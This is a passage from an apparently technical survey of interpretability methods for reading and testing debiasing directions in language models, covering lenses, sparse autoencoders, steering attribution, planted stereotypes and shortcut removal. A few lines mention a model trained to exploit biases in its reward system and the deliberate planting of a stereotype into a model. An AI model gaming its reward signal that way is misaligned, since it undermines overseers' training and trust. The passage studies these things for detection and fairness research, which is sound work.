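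The averaging can also hide a strong effect. If the effect of v through the later layers were +2 in half of all contexts and −2 in the other half, J_ℓ v would be zero and the lens would show nothing. A race direction could behave like this if it helped candidates on one kind of form and hurt them on another.

To check the lens, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. "Soccer" scored highly just before the model answered, and when they swapped the "Soccer" component for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In a model trained to exploit biases in its reward system, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

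Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits of the lens. It works only for concepts that are single tokens, which excludes concepts such as "names common among Black Americans". Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the next word. It also captures only a small part of most vectors. The researchers built vectors for many concepts from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and approximated each with 16 J-lens vectors. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6–7% of a vector's variance. That small part still mattered most for what the model reported. Swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

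Bias may depend on the part of the direction that the lens does not read. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model the same passage after one of two questions. One asked for the next word, which required sensitivity to a property such as tense, dialect or register, and the other asked the model to name the property. In the tense example, "past" appeared in the lens only after the second question, although the model's prediction respected the tense either way. A model could likewise use an applicant's dialect in a hiring decision without any word for it appearing in the lens. One could test this by splitting a debiasing vector into the part the lens reads and the remainder, ablating each separately, and seeing which ablation closes the gap in decisions.

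The improvement over the logit lens may depend on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models in the original study by Gurnee and colleagues. They found that the logit lens captured much of the same structure in those models, but less reliably. Running both lenses takes little extra work, since the public collection *Jacobian Lens* has ready-made matrices for specific models. The tuned lens, an older alternative, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found it less useful because it tended to show the final answer rather than the intermediate concepts.

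### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require a concept to be a single word. Its encoder turns an activation a into one number per feature, and its decoder adds up the corresponding vectors to rebuild the activation:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc detects one feature, and each column of W_dec is the vector that the feature contributes. σ sets negative values to zero. Training keeps the rebuilt activation â close to a while leaving most entries of f at zero. Researchers label each feature, usually from the texts that activate it most, so the labels have the weaknesses of that method. Researchers can use these labels to correct a classifier by removing features it shouldn't rely on.

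Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* why it is misleading to put a debiasing vector in place of *a* and read off the active features. They estimated a difference-of-means vector for corrigibility at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and ran it through a public autoencoder. They also ran a vector of zeros, which contains nothing. The table shows the five most active features for each.

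| Rank | Corrigibility vector: feature | Activation | Zero vector: feature | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4888 | 95.04 | 4888 | 89.06 |
| 2 | 15603 | 36.34 | 15603 | 35.94 |
| 3 | 12695 | 22.64 | 7589 | 19.80 |
| 4 | 7589 | 18.89 | 15471 | 11.84 |
| 5 | 2350 | 11.35 | 2350 | 10.74 |

Four of the five features appear in both lists with nearly the same activations. These activations come from b_enc, the encoder's constants, because the steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation and contributes little. Only feature 12695 clearly gets much of its activation from the vector, since its activation for the zero vector must have been below 10.74.

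Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along feature 4888 whatever the text is about, and the encoder learned a large positive constant to cancel it. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes that shared component from the steering vector, but the encoder still adds the constant. By the table's figures, the vector adds about 6 to the feature's activation and the constant about 89. A vector ten times as long would add about 60, raising the irrelevant feature's activation from about 95 to about 149.

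The other problem is that σ discards negative values, while a difference between two groups has both signs. Of the features active on either set of prompts for corrigibility, 51.2% were more active on the negative set. The autoencoder gave these features an activation of zero, so they seemed to contribute nothing to the corrigibility vector. In a race vector, it would similarly drop features more active for White candidates.

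A negative component of one feature can also appear as a positive component of another. Suppose one feature's vector is (1, 0) and another's is (−0.82, 0.57), so they point in nearly opposite directions. A steering vector of (−1, 0) simply means less of the first feature. But its dot product with the second is 0.82, so an encoder that detects features by dot products (ignoring its constants) would activate the second feature and set the first to zero. Mayne and colleagues found this pattern with features 14004 and 3517, whose vectors had a cosine of −0.82. Feature 3517 was seldom active on either set of prompts, yet it appeared in the steering vector's decomposition.

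### Better ways to use the dictionary

One alternative keeps the autoencoder's dictionary but replaces its encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for a small set of feature vectors whose weighted sum approximates the steering vector. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports finding many interpretable features this way and using combinations of them to steer a Phi-3 Mini model. An earlier attempt with related methods had been less successful. The search avoids the encoder's constants, but Mayne and colleagues note that any such method must still deal with negative components and with features that point in nearly opposite directions. The J-lens has the same difficulty when used to break a vector into parts, because Gurnee and colleagues allow only non-negative weights.

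Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing the two groups' activations first and subtracting afterwards:

feature difference = average f(group A) − average f(group B)

The autoencoder then processes only real activations, and the differences can have either sign. For résumés, a positive value would mean that a feature is more active for Black candidates, and a negative value that it is more active for White candidates. The method's weakness is that it combines the errors of two decompositions. One could check the result by multiplying the feature differences by W_dec to rebuild a vector, then steering separately with the rebuilt vector and with the remainder of the original direction. If the remainder produces most of the debiasing, the readable features don't explain the effect.

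Training autoencoders on averaged activations may help with vectors that come from averages. Anthropic describes autoencoders trained on the residual stream averaged over a whole turn of conversation, which captured more of a transcript's high-level character. But a debiasing vector is a difference between two averages, so it would still lack the component that all ordinary text shares. It would be safer to decompose each average separately and then subtract the results.

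Features that give a good decomposition may still steer a model poorly. In AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering. Poor steering matters less if the features are used only to suggest what a debiasing vector contains.

### One vector, two readings

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, two tools produced different interpretations of the same vector. It was a "bias vector" in the technical sense, unrelated to prejudice. The researchers trained it on 400 concepts so that Gemma-3 27B would answer "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and name the concept when they had injected one, and "No" when they hadn't. On 100 new concepts, adding the vector at layer 29 raised detection by 75 percentage points without causing any false alarms.

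The autoencoder associated the vector mainly with function words, such as "the" and "of", and with delimiters. The logit lens instead showed a general "YES", most clearly in layers 33 to 36. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* attributes the difference to what each tool ranks. The autoencoder ranks features by how much they respond to the vector, and the logit lens ranks directions by how strongly they affect the next token. A feature can be high on one list and low on the other, as these invented numbers show:

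| Feature | Response to the vector | Effect on "Yes" per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Agreement | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Enthusiasm | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The researchers therefore multiply the two quantities, a method they call steering attribution. The sum of these products over all the features at one layer, plus a term for the autoencoder's error, gives the vector's total effect on the answer. The method would suit a debiasing vector well, with the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" in the hiring decision as the target.

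Neither reading described the vector's behaviour well. It did not cause the false alarms that would be expected if it simply made "yes" more likely. It also had side effects that neither list suggested. When a hint changed the model's answer to an MMLU exam question, the model acknowledged this in its written reasoning 37.5% of the time without the vector and 21.5% with it, and its responses became about half as long. On a harder science benchmark, the rate of acknowledgement fell from 44.6% to 19.4%. The researchers think the vector induces a more assertive style, probably because its training examples were short and declarative.

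The study also found that a feature's direct push towards a word can be a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. The researchers took the 200 features they had found in the model's MLP layers that pushed most strongly towards "Yes", and reset them to their values without an injected concept. This hardly affected detection. Resetting the 200 that pushed most strongly towards "No" cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. These features normally kept the model answering "No", and the injected concept led to detection by switching them off.

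### Following the vector through later layers

Some vectors become readable only after the model has processed them. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced steering vectors for one behaviour through three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each head in an attention layer computes scores that determine which earlier tokens to attend to, then copies transformed information from those tokens. Cheng and colleagues blocked the steering vector's influence on the scores and on the copied information in turn, and measured how far the success rate of steering fell.

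| What they blocked | Average fall, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Changes in where heads attend | 8.8 |
| All changes in what heads copy | 64.0 |
| The vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 47.0 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.2 |

So the vectors influenced attention mostly through what the heads copied. Their direct effect on the MLPs was nearly as important as their direct effect on copying, but the researchers studied the MLPs less closely.

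To read what a head copies, they multiplied the steering vector by the head's own matrix and applied the logit lens to the result:

value vector of head k = (s ⊙ γ) W_k

where s is the steering vector, γ holds the weights of the layer's normalisation step, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and W_k is the matrix that determines what head k copies. The input affects the size of this contribution but not its direction. One vector for Gemma 2 2B gave meaningless strings such as "httphttps" under the ordinary logit lens. After passing through individual heads, it gave words such as "prohibition" and "honesty".

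This would be easy to try on a race direction. Affine editing changes an activation by some multiple of that direction, so the formula applies to the edit as well as to steering. But a model has hundreds of heads, and Cheng and colleagues displayed words selected from the top 20 for the most important heads. One of those heads made sense only when they reversed the sign of its vector. With that much choice, some heads might produce race-related words for any vector, so the test needs random directions run through the same heads for comparison.

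They also found that vectors estimated by different methods, with cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 between them, worked through largely the same connections between components. This could partly explain why vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects, although the finding comes from a single behaviour and may not hold for bias.

Anthropic's researchers used later layers to separate the two "green" features. The one that didn't affect the answer fed mostly into features for colour codes in programming, where green is 00FF00. The other fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". They then had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the members of ten groups of similar-looking features by how likely each was to change the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5. With only the top texts,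 the model scored 0.457, barely better than random. Adding the words each feature directly promotes improved the score to 0.446, while adding the downstream features instead improved it to 0.381. Using all three gave 0.355, still far from reliable.

### Reading single neurons

A sparse autoencoder has to learn its dictionary of vectors, but the model's MLP neurons already provide one. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap applied the J-lens to these output vectors instead of only looking at what activates each neuron.

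In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron made "John" more likely both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judging by its inputs alone, the neuron seems to respond to unrelated things, and an automated description of those inputs didn't mention "John", but its effect on the output is simple. The neuron's activation is negative in these cases, so it adds the reverse of its stored vector, and reading only the stored vector would miss the word. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

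*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* selected neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without labelled training examples. These neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering models.

Neurons offer a second way to find a debiasing direction. A researcher could choose neurons whose outputs concern race and compare their output vectors with a direction estimated from résumés. The neurons wouldn't share the accidental differences in that set of résumés, so close agreement would support the label "race". Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the model may represent race across many neurons without clear descriptions.

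### Descriptions in sentences

A list of tokens or features can't easily express "a formal application from someone whose name suggests a working-class background". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe activations in text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the language model turns an activation into text, and another turns the text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The descriptions included user traits that the context only implied, such as gender or occupation, so the method is promising for finding social bias.

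The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or even readable descriptions. The second model might recover information from word choice or punctuation that means nothing to a human reader. The first model might also add details that fit the rest of the description but aren't in the activation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with other methods.

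A debiasing vector would also be an unusual input, because the models were trained on whole activations, not differences between them. Describing the same résumé under two names and comparing the texts would be safer. One could also change only "Black" to "White" in the description of one résumé and run both versions through the second model. The difference between the two rebuilt activations is a direction that comes from a stated change in race, and its cosine with the debiasing direction would measure how closely the two align.

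### Testing a label on new behaviour

Any of these tools can produce a plausible label. To test the label, researchers need to use it to make predictions about inputs and decisions they did not use to choose it.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, measured against random text. Replacing a removed neuron's real activations with simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage. The judge also wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

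The comparison with random text is a fairly easy test, because even a vague label can distinguish a résumé from a recipe. For a debiasing direction, comparisons on which the candidate labels disagree are more useful. Suppose the labels "Black applicant" and "rare first name" give the same prediction on 90 of 100 pairs of résumés. If the first label is always right, the second is still right 90% of the time. Only the other ten pairs can separate the two labels, so it makes sense to write more pairs like them, such as a White applicant with a rare name and an applicant with a common name who states that he is Black.

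Predicting the projection is still different from predicting what the model will do with it. Anthropic's researchers tested a prediction about the model's behaviour using the "green" feature that had seemed to do nothing. If the feature concerned colour codes, it should affect the answer to a question about them. They asked the model for the hex value of green, and suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

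A race direction should pass a similar test. If the label is right, steering along the direction should change the model's guess about an applicant's race but not its answer about whether the applicant meets a minimum age. To keep researchers from adjusting the label to fit the results, someone who doesn't know which effects belong to which direction could try to match the labels of five directions to their measured effects, listed in random order. Random guessing would get one of the five right on average.

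## Separating the group from the stereotype and from known shortcuts

A direction that shifts a model's guess about an applicant's gender might represent gender itself or a stereotype about gender, such as that nurses are women. To tell these apart, researchers check what else an edit changes. An edit is selective if it removes the behaviour it targets and leaves related abilities intact. Removing only the stereotype about nurses should leave the model able to tell that Mary is probably a woman, while removing gender should eliminate both the stereotype and that ability, because a model that can't distinguish women from men can't associate nursing with women.

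An edit can seem to remove only a stereotype even when it affects recognition of the group equally. Suppose the log-odds of "Female" over "Male" are 4 for the name Mary and 0.5 for the word "nurse", and an edit lowers both by 1. The model still classifies Mary as female, at 3, but now classifies the nurse as male, at −0.5. Accuracy on names hasn't changed and the stereotype seems to be gone, although both log-odds fell by the same amount. One safeguard is to compare log-odds instead of counting answers. Another is to look for a second edit with the opposite effect, which damages recognition and leaves the stereotype in place. If both edits exist, a difference in difficulty between the two tasks can't explain the results.

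### Names, professions and education levels

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, applied this idea to Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt listed eight words and told the model to write a label after each one. In some prompts the words were names and the labels were races or genders, so the task was ordinary recognition. In others the words were professions, so any consistent choice of race or gender was a stereotype. A further task asked for the education level of each profession. For professions, they measured bias with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

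KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)]

where P(c) is the share of answers in category c and R(c) is a reference share. The reference was an equal split for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education. A score of zero means that the answers match the reference.

The researchers chose sparse autoencoder features in two ways. Attribution estimates how much less probable the model's label would become if a feature were zero, so it finds features that influence the output. Correlation finds features whose activation follows the demographic label. They set the top 100 features in each layer to zero at the last token before the hyphen that separates the word from the label.

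| Features removed | Task used to choose them | Name accuracy | Bias score for professions | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Gender of names | 87.3% → 88.0% | 0.686 → 0.644 | −6.1% |
| Attribution | Race of names | 94.9% → 92.9% | 0.910 → 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Correlation | Race of names | 94.9% → 95.2% | 0.910 → 1.125 | +23.6% |
| Correlation | Race of professions | 94.9% → 81.1% | 0.910 → 1.011 | +11.1% |
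| Attribution | Education of professions | – | 1.692 → 2.969 | +75.5% |
| Correlation | Education of professions | – | 1.692 → 1.172 | −30.7% |

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition have independent mechanisms. The race results support this best because they include both an edit that lowered bias by a third with little loss of recognition and one that damaged recognition while bias rose slightly.

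The evidence for the gender result is much weaker. Each of the 41 professions appeared only eight times. The scores for "CEO" and "supervisor" each fell by 0.54, and the score for "cook" fell by 0.59. These three drops account for nearly all of the fall in the average. With logarithms to base 2, a score falls by 0.54 when one of eight unanimous answers switches, and by 0.59 when one of seven does. The 6.1% reduction therefore seems to come from about three changed answers out of 328.

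In the education task, removing attribution features made the model answer "Bachelor" for almost every profession. Its answers for teachers went from 75% Bachelor and 25% Master to 100% Bachelor. Removing correlation features spread the answers out, which brought the average closer to the labour statistics. But the share of lawyers given a doctorate fell from 100% to 43%, and 29% were given a bachelor's degree. Since American lawyers normally need a professional law degree, some of this apparent debiasing may have come from the model losing knowledge about the profession.

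### Separate mechanisms or separable measurements

The race result is too large to come from a few answers, but it depends on the prompt's format. When the model had to write the label before the word, every ablation increased racial bias and substantially lowered accuracy on names. A mechanism for racial stereotypes shouldn't depend on whether the label comes before or after the word.

The strongest attribution features respond to dates and numbers, programming syntax and technical terms, according to their descriptions. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and associates competence with certain groups. However, their prompts contain lists in a rigid format and almost no formal prose. It seems at least as likely that these features help the model produce such lists.

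Any edit that makes the answers more varied will also lower the bias score, even if it only disrupts the model, because a model that assigned races at random would score close to zero. Some of the effect appears to be general, since the attribution features chosen for education cut gender bias by 9.7%, more than the features chosen from gendered names did. Shan and Mueller tested four sets of features, including those shared by both methods and the attribution features that correlation had not picked out, but none of the sets was random.

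They then removed features chosen from the gender–profession task and tested the model on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun's gender conflicts with the majority gender of the occupation. Attribution ablation raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the other 480 stayed at about 83%, judging by the reported averages. The gain appears confined to sentences that violate a stereotype, but removing any of the four feature sets raised accuracy on those sentences to between 78% and 80%. That includes the shared features, whose removal had slightly increased gender bias on the profession lists. If removing random features did the same, the gain would be little evidence of a mechanism for stereotypes.

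These results show that recognising groups and stereotyping them can be measured separately. For race, in one prompt format, they also suggest that the two tasks rely on partly different features. They don't establish that the model has a separate mechanism for each.

### Keeping the group out of the contrast

A cleaner approach is to build a contrast that excludes the group. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, using questions about social groups. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the question asks who was uncomfortable with the phone. They kept the situation the same and looked for features that responded differently to the answers "grandfather" and "grandson".

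Those answers still name people of different ages. A feature for old age would therefore pass the test as easily as a feature for the stereotype, unless the reverse question, who was comfortable with the phone, is equally common in the data. This may explain why 123 of the 139 features with ready-made descriptions matched the social category. Ablating single features sometimes lowered measured bias and sometimes raised it, and no feature had a consistent effect across categories. The results thus give no sign of a general stereotype feature that works for age, gender and disability.

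The study also helps explain why attribution and correlation choose such different features. Linear classifiers separated stereotyped from correct answers best in the middle layers, while the estimated influence on the output peaked at the last layer. The two peaks were 36% to 53% of the model's depth apart. Features chosen by their influence on the answer may therefore sit close to the output, where a simple push towards one label is a likely explanation for their effect.

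*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* avoided the problem by leaving groups out of the estimation data. The researchers derived a direction for expertise by contrasting sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences from beginners. Steering Gemma-2-2B one way along this direction raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering it the opposite way lowered the rate to 24.8%. They then added phrases like "For reference, I'm a woman" to questions about work and measured the projection onto the direction. In Gemma-2-2B, the projection was higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users.

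The training sentences mentioned no groups, so the direction can't simply be a group direction. If naming a group moves the projection, the model may associate that group with competence. But almost any change in wording moves an activation a little, so phrases such as "I'm a cyclist" would be a useful comparison.

The opposite approach is to edit the group representation and check whether that removes the bias. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) identified neurons associated with race and ethnicity cues and reversed the signs of highly active ones. The association with biased behaviour persisted. Either the model encoded the same information elsewhere, or its bias didn't depend mainly on those neurons.

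### An early attempt with labelled features

Researchers had already run into the problem of selectivity in the first large test of feature steering for social bias, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, adding each at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's exam scores held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

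One feature responded to discussions of gender bias. Raising its steering strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although age has no obvious connection with the feature. Similarly, a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself. The researchers had chosen the features by the texts that activated them, and they concluded that those texts did not reliably predict the effects of steering.

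Two features reduced all nine kinds of bias in BBQ. One responded to neutrality and the other to presenting multiple perspectives. The neutrality feature slightly lowered accuracy, which would happen if it pushed the model towards answering that it can't tell, even when the text contains the answer. This explanation fits the perspectives feature less well, because accuracy stayed steady with it.

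*Shifting Perspectives*, a later paper, estimated a separate vector for each kind of bias. Vectors optimised on BBQ improved BBQ scores by 12.8% on average, but improved scores on StereoSet, another benchmark of stereotypes, by only 1%. Much of the benefit on BBQ may therefore depend on its particular questions and answer options.

### Planting a stereotype

Researchers who plant a stereotype in a model know exactly which association to look for. Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, added one token to a model's vocabulary and trained its vectors on 500 short paragraphs about people from an imaginary country. In one version, these people were always late. They froze the rest of the model, so the stereotype could affect the output only through components that already existed.

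The researchers next asked the same 100 questions about the imaginary country and about real ones. They looked for attention heads that favoured the stereotyped answer when the new token was present, and switched them off. Finally, they asked about real countries with real stereotypes, and a language model graded the replies from 0 (no stereotype) to 3.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the full method lowered the average grade from 1.34 to 0.38. The method includes a prompt telling the model to avoid stereotypes, which lowered the grade to 0.62 by itself. A more informative experiment left out the prompt and switched off 12 heads found only with the planted stereotype, 12 found only by the ordinary search, or 12 chosen at random.

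| Model | No edit | Random heads | Heads from ordinary search | Heads from planted stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Switching off the heads from the planted stereotype produced a larger reduction than switching off the others in four of the five models, usually by a small margin. Switching off random heads produced nearly half as large a reduction on average, so some of the effect is specific to the chosen heads, but much of it comes from switching off any heads at all.

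The heads found with the planted stereotype and those found by the ordinary search overlapped by only about half. Islam and colleagues take this to mean that planting a stereotype reveals heads the ordinary search misses. Another possible explanation is that the new token may produce the same words through a somewhat different mechanism from natural stereotypes. In support of their view, copying the activations of 30 such heads into the original Llama-3.2-3B raised its grade from 1.34 to 1.82, close to the 2.00 of the model with the planted token.

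They also suggest that stereotyping is separate from factual knowledge, because their edits reduced stereotypes not used in training. But this doesn't show that the model can still answer factual questions about those countries, and MMLU, which they used to check general ability, rarely tests facts about nationalities. A selectivity test would check whether the edited model can still name the capital of Italy and recognize that a person named Giulia is likely to be Italian, while no longer describing Italians as reckless drivers.

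### SHIFT: removing a shortcut that predicts every label

Training a classifier on data with a known shortcut provides a stricter check, because researchers can measure how much the classifier relies on that shortcut. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used professional biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A linear classifier trained on a language model's activations could reach high accuracy on these biographies by using profession, gender or both. Its weight vector is therefore likely to combine profession and gender, possibly with other features.

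Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that most affect the classifier's predictions.
2. Have a person read each feature's top texts and its effects on the output, and mark those irrelevant to profession.
3. Set the marked features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still removed.

They marked 55 of 67 features in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often a prediction matched the person's gender under the training rule, so 50% means the predictions didn't rely on gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession. All figures are percentages.

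| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Marked features removed | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Marked features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
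| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Removing the marked features almost eliminated the reliance on gender, while removing the same number of random features had no effect. In Gemma, removing the marked features also damaged the profession signal, but retraining on the biased biographies restored it without bringing back the reliance on gender.

Researchers later turned the method into a benchmark. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human reader with a language model and scored the result as

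S = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

*SAEBench* (2025) uses the same score on biographies and on Amazon reviews. For the results in the table above, the score is 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma, although the ablation removed the gender shortcut slightly more completely in Gemma. Gemma's score is lower because the metric also penalises damage to the profession signal. Reporting gender accuracy alongside the score would help distinguish this damage from incomplete removal of the gender shortcut.

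### How much of the shortcut was single words

Biographies reveal gender mostly through words like "she" and "Mr", so the test may be easier than it looks. The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* makes this objection with experiments on Pythia. Removing only the 10 marked features at the embedding, before any layer has processed the text, gave 85.6% accuracy on profession overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Removing the other 45 gave 84% overall but only 58.5% for the worst group.

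The simplest alternative, which needed no autoencoder, was to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and train a classifier on an early layer. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, as good as SHIFT with retraining.

A commenter on the post accepts that word deletion matches SHIFT here and that SHIFT may work only because it amounts to word deletion. But the commenter points out that word deletion works only if someone already suspects gender, while reading the features could reveal a shortcut nobody had noticed. That advantage would matter in hiring, where a model may rely on a correlate of race that no one has thought to label.

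Adapting SHIFT to a race direction would reverse which features are marked for removal. Race is the property the direction is supposed to contain, so an annotator would keep the race features and mark those for name length, formality or social class. If the direction still closed the gap in decisions without the marked features, the label "race" would be more credible.

### The angle between two probes

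A quicker test is to train one probe for the task and another for the suspected shortcut, then measure the angle between their weight vectors. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) uses the absolute cosine of this angle, which is 0 if the vectors are orthogonal and 1 if they lie along the same line.

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on data where a shortcut agreed with the label up to 99% of the time. In two cases, the models classified the sentiment of film reviews. The negative reviews were in capitals in one case, and in the other each review began with "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:" according to its label. In the third case, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut was the number of words the sentences shared.

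The test worked best for capital letters, where the cosine in the deeper layers stayed at about 0.26 or higher and Llama's accuracy on ordinary text fell from 93.2% to 49.0%. It worked poorly for speaker labels and shared words. In Llama, the cosine was roughly 0.1 to 0.15 for both, yet the gap between test data with and without the shortcut was 30 points for speaker labels and 15 for shared words. The paper treats speaker labels as the harmless case, which doesn't fit a 30-point gap.

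Orthogonal probes can't rule out a shortcut. If sentiment lies on one axis and the speaker label on another, their cosine is 0, but a classifier that adds the two values still relies on both equally. The angle measures whether the two signals overlap in the activations, while the classifier's weights determine whether it uses them. Small samples also make the cosine noisy. The probes for film reviews used only 100 examples, and two unrelated probes trained on that few could easily have a cosine of around 1/√100, or 0.1. Training probes on shuffled labels would show how large a cosine chance alone produces.

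Singh also penalized overlap between the two probes during training. Accuracy without the shortcut rose by exactly 10.0 percentage points for capital letters and shared words in two models, but stayed the same for speaker labels. Four identical increases would be an unlikely coincidence, so they should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

If a debiasing direction has a high cosine similarity with a known shortcut, that is a good reason to suspect the direction is a mixture, but a low cosine similarity isn't enough to rule that out.

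### Vectors from groups that differ only in the shortcut

If the shortcut has labels, one can estimate its vector directly. Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, did this for MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, contradict it, or do neither. Words like "no" and "never" are common in the contradictions, so classifiers learn to treat them as a sign of contradiction. The researchers took only the contradictions, computed the difference in mean activations between those with and without such words, and ablated it.

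This design holds the right answer constant, so the vector can't simply be a push towards "contradiction". The same idea would improve a race vector. A researcher could keep only the résumé pairs where the model gave the same answer under both names, which would remove most of any push towards "Yes" or "No".

The published numbers aren't reliable enough to judge how well the method works on text. After ablation at every layer, the reported accuracy is 77.7% for the worst group and 73.0% on average, which is impossible because the average can't be lower than every group's accuracy. The figures for the unedited text classifier are also identical to those for a dataset of celebrity faces, which suggests a copying error. The results on images are clearer. On bird photographs in which the background predicts the species, worst-group accuracy rose from 62% to between 76% and 84%, depending on the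 version of the method. Retraining with a method designed for this problem reached 91%.

### From planted shortcuts to ordinary bias

The most reliable way to detect these shortcuts was to test the classifier on data where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Accuracy dropped whether the shortcut was gender, capital letters, speaker labels or shared words. This test doesn't require access to activations, but the tester must know which shortcut to balance. Of the tests that look inside the model, reading the features worked best, because it located the gender signal without gender labels and passed a random control.

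Even so, Marks and colleagues marked the features themselves, after choosing gender as the shortcut. Someone who knows the shortcut may see it in features that would otherwise look ambiguous. In a stricter version, readers would be given several classifiers, some with different shortcuts and some with none, and asked to identify which shortcut, if any, each one uses.

Planted shortcuts are also unusually strong. In the biographies, gender predicted every training label. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, race changed interview rates by at most 12%, so the features responsible could rank far below those for skills and experience, and someone who examined only the 50 or so most influential features might miss them. Correlates of race such as social class are harder to separate because there is no short list of words to delete.

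Researchers could measure this limit by planting the same shortcut so that it agreed with the label 99%, 80%, 65% or 55% of the time, and recording where each test stopped finding it. If reading features failed below 80%, then finding no social class in a race direction would be weak evidence that class was absent, because its influence might well be weaker than that.

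## How many dimensions carry the bias

When removing a race direction leaves some racial bias in place, a common explanation is that the model's encoding of race is distributed. "Distributed" can mean four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Claim | Small example | What a simple removal leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Several directions in one layer | The groups differ by (1, 1) in free text and by (1, −1) in lists | Ablating (1, 0) leaves a gap on the other axis in both formats |
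| Many neurons behind one direction | The direction has the value 0.02 on each of 2,500 neurons | Switching off 400 neurons leaves 84% of the projection |
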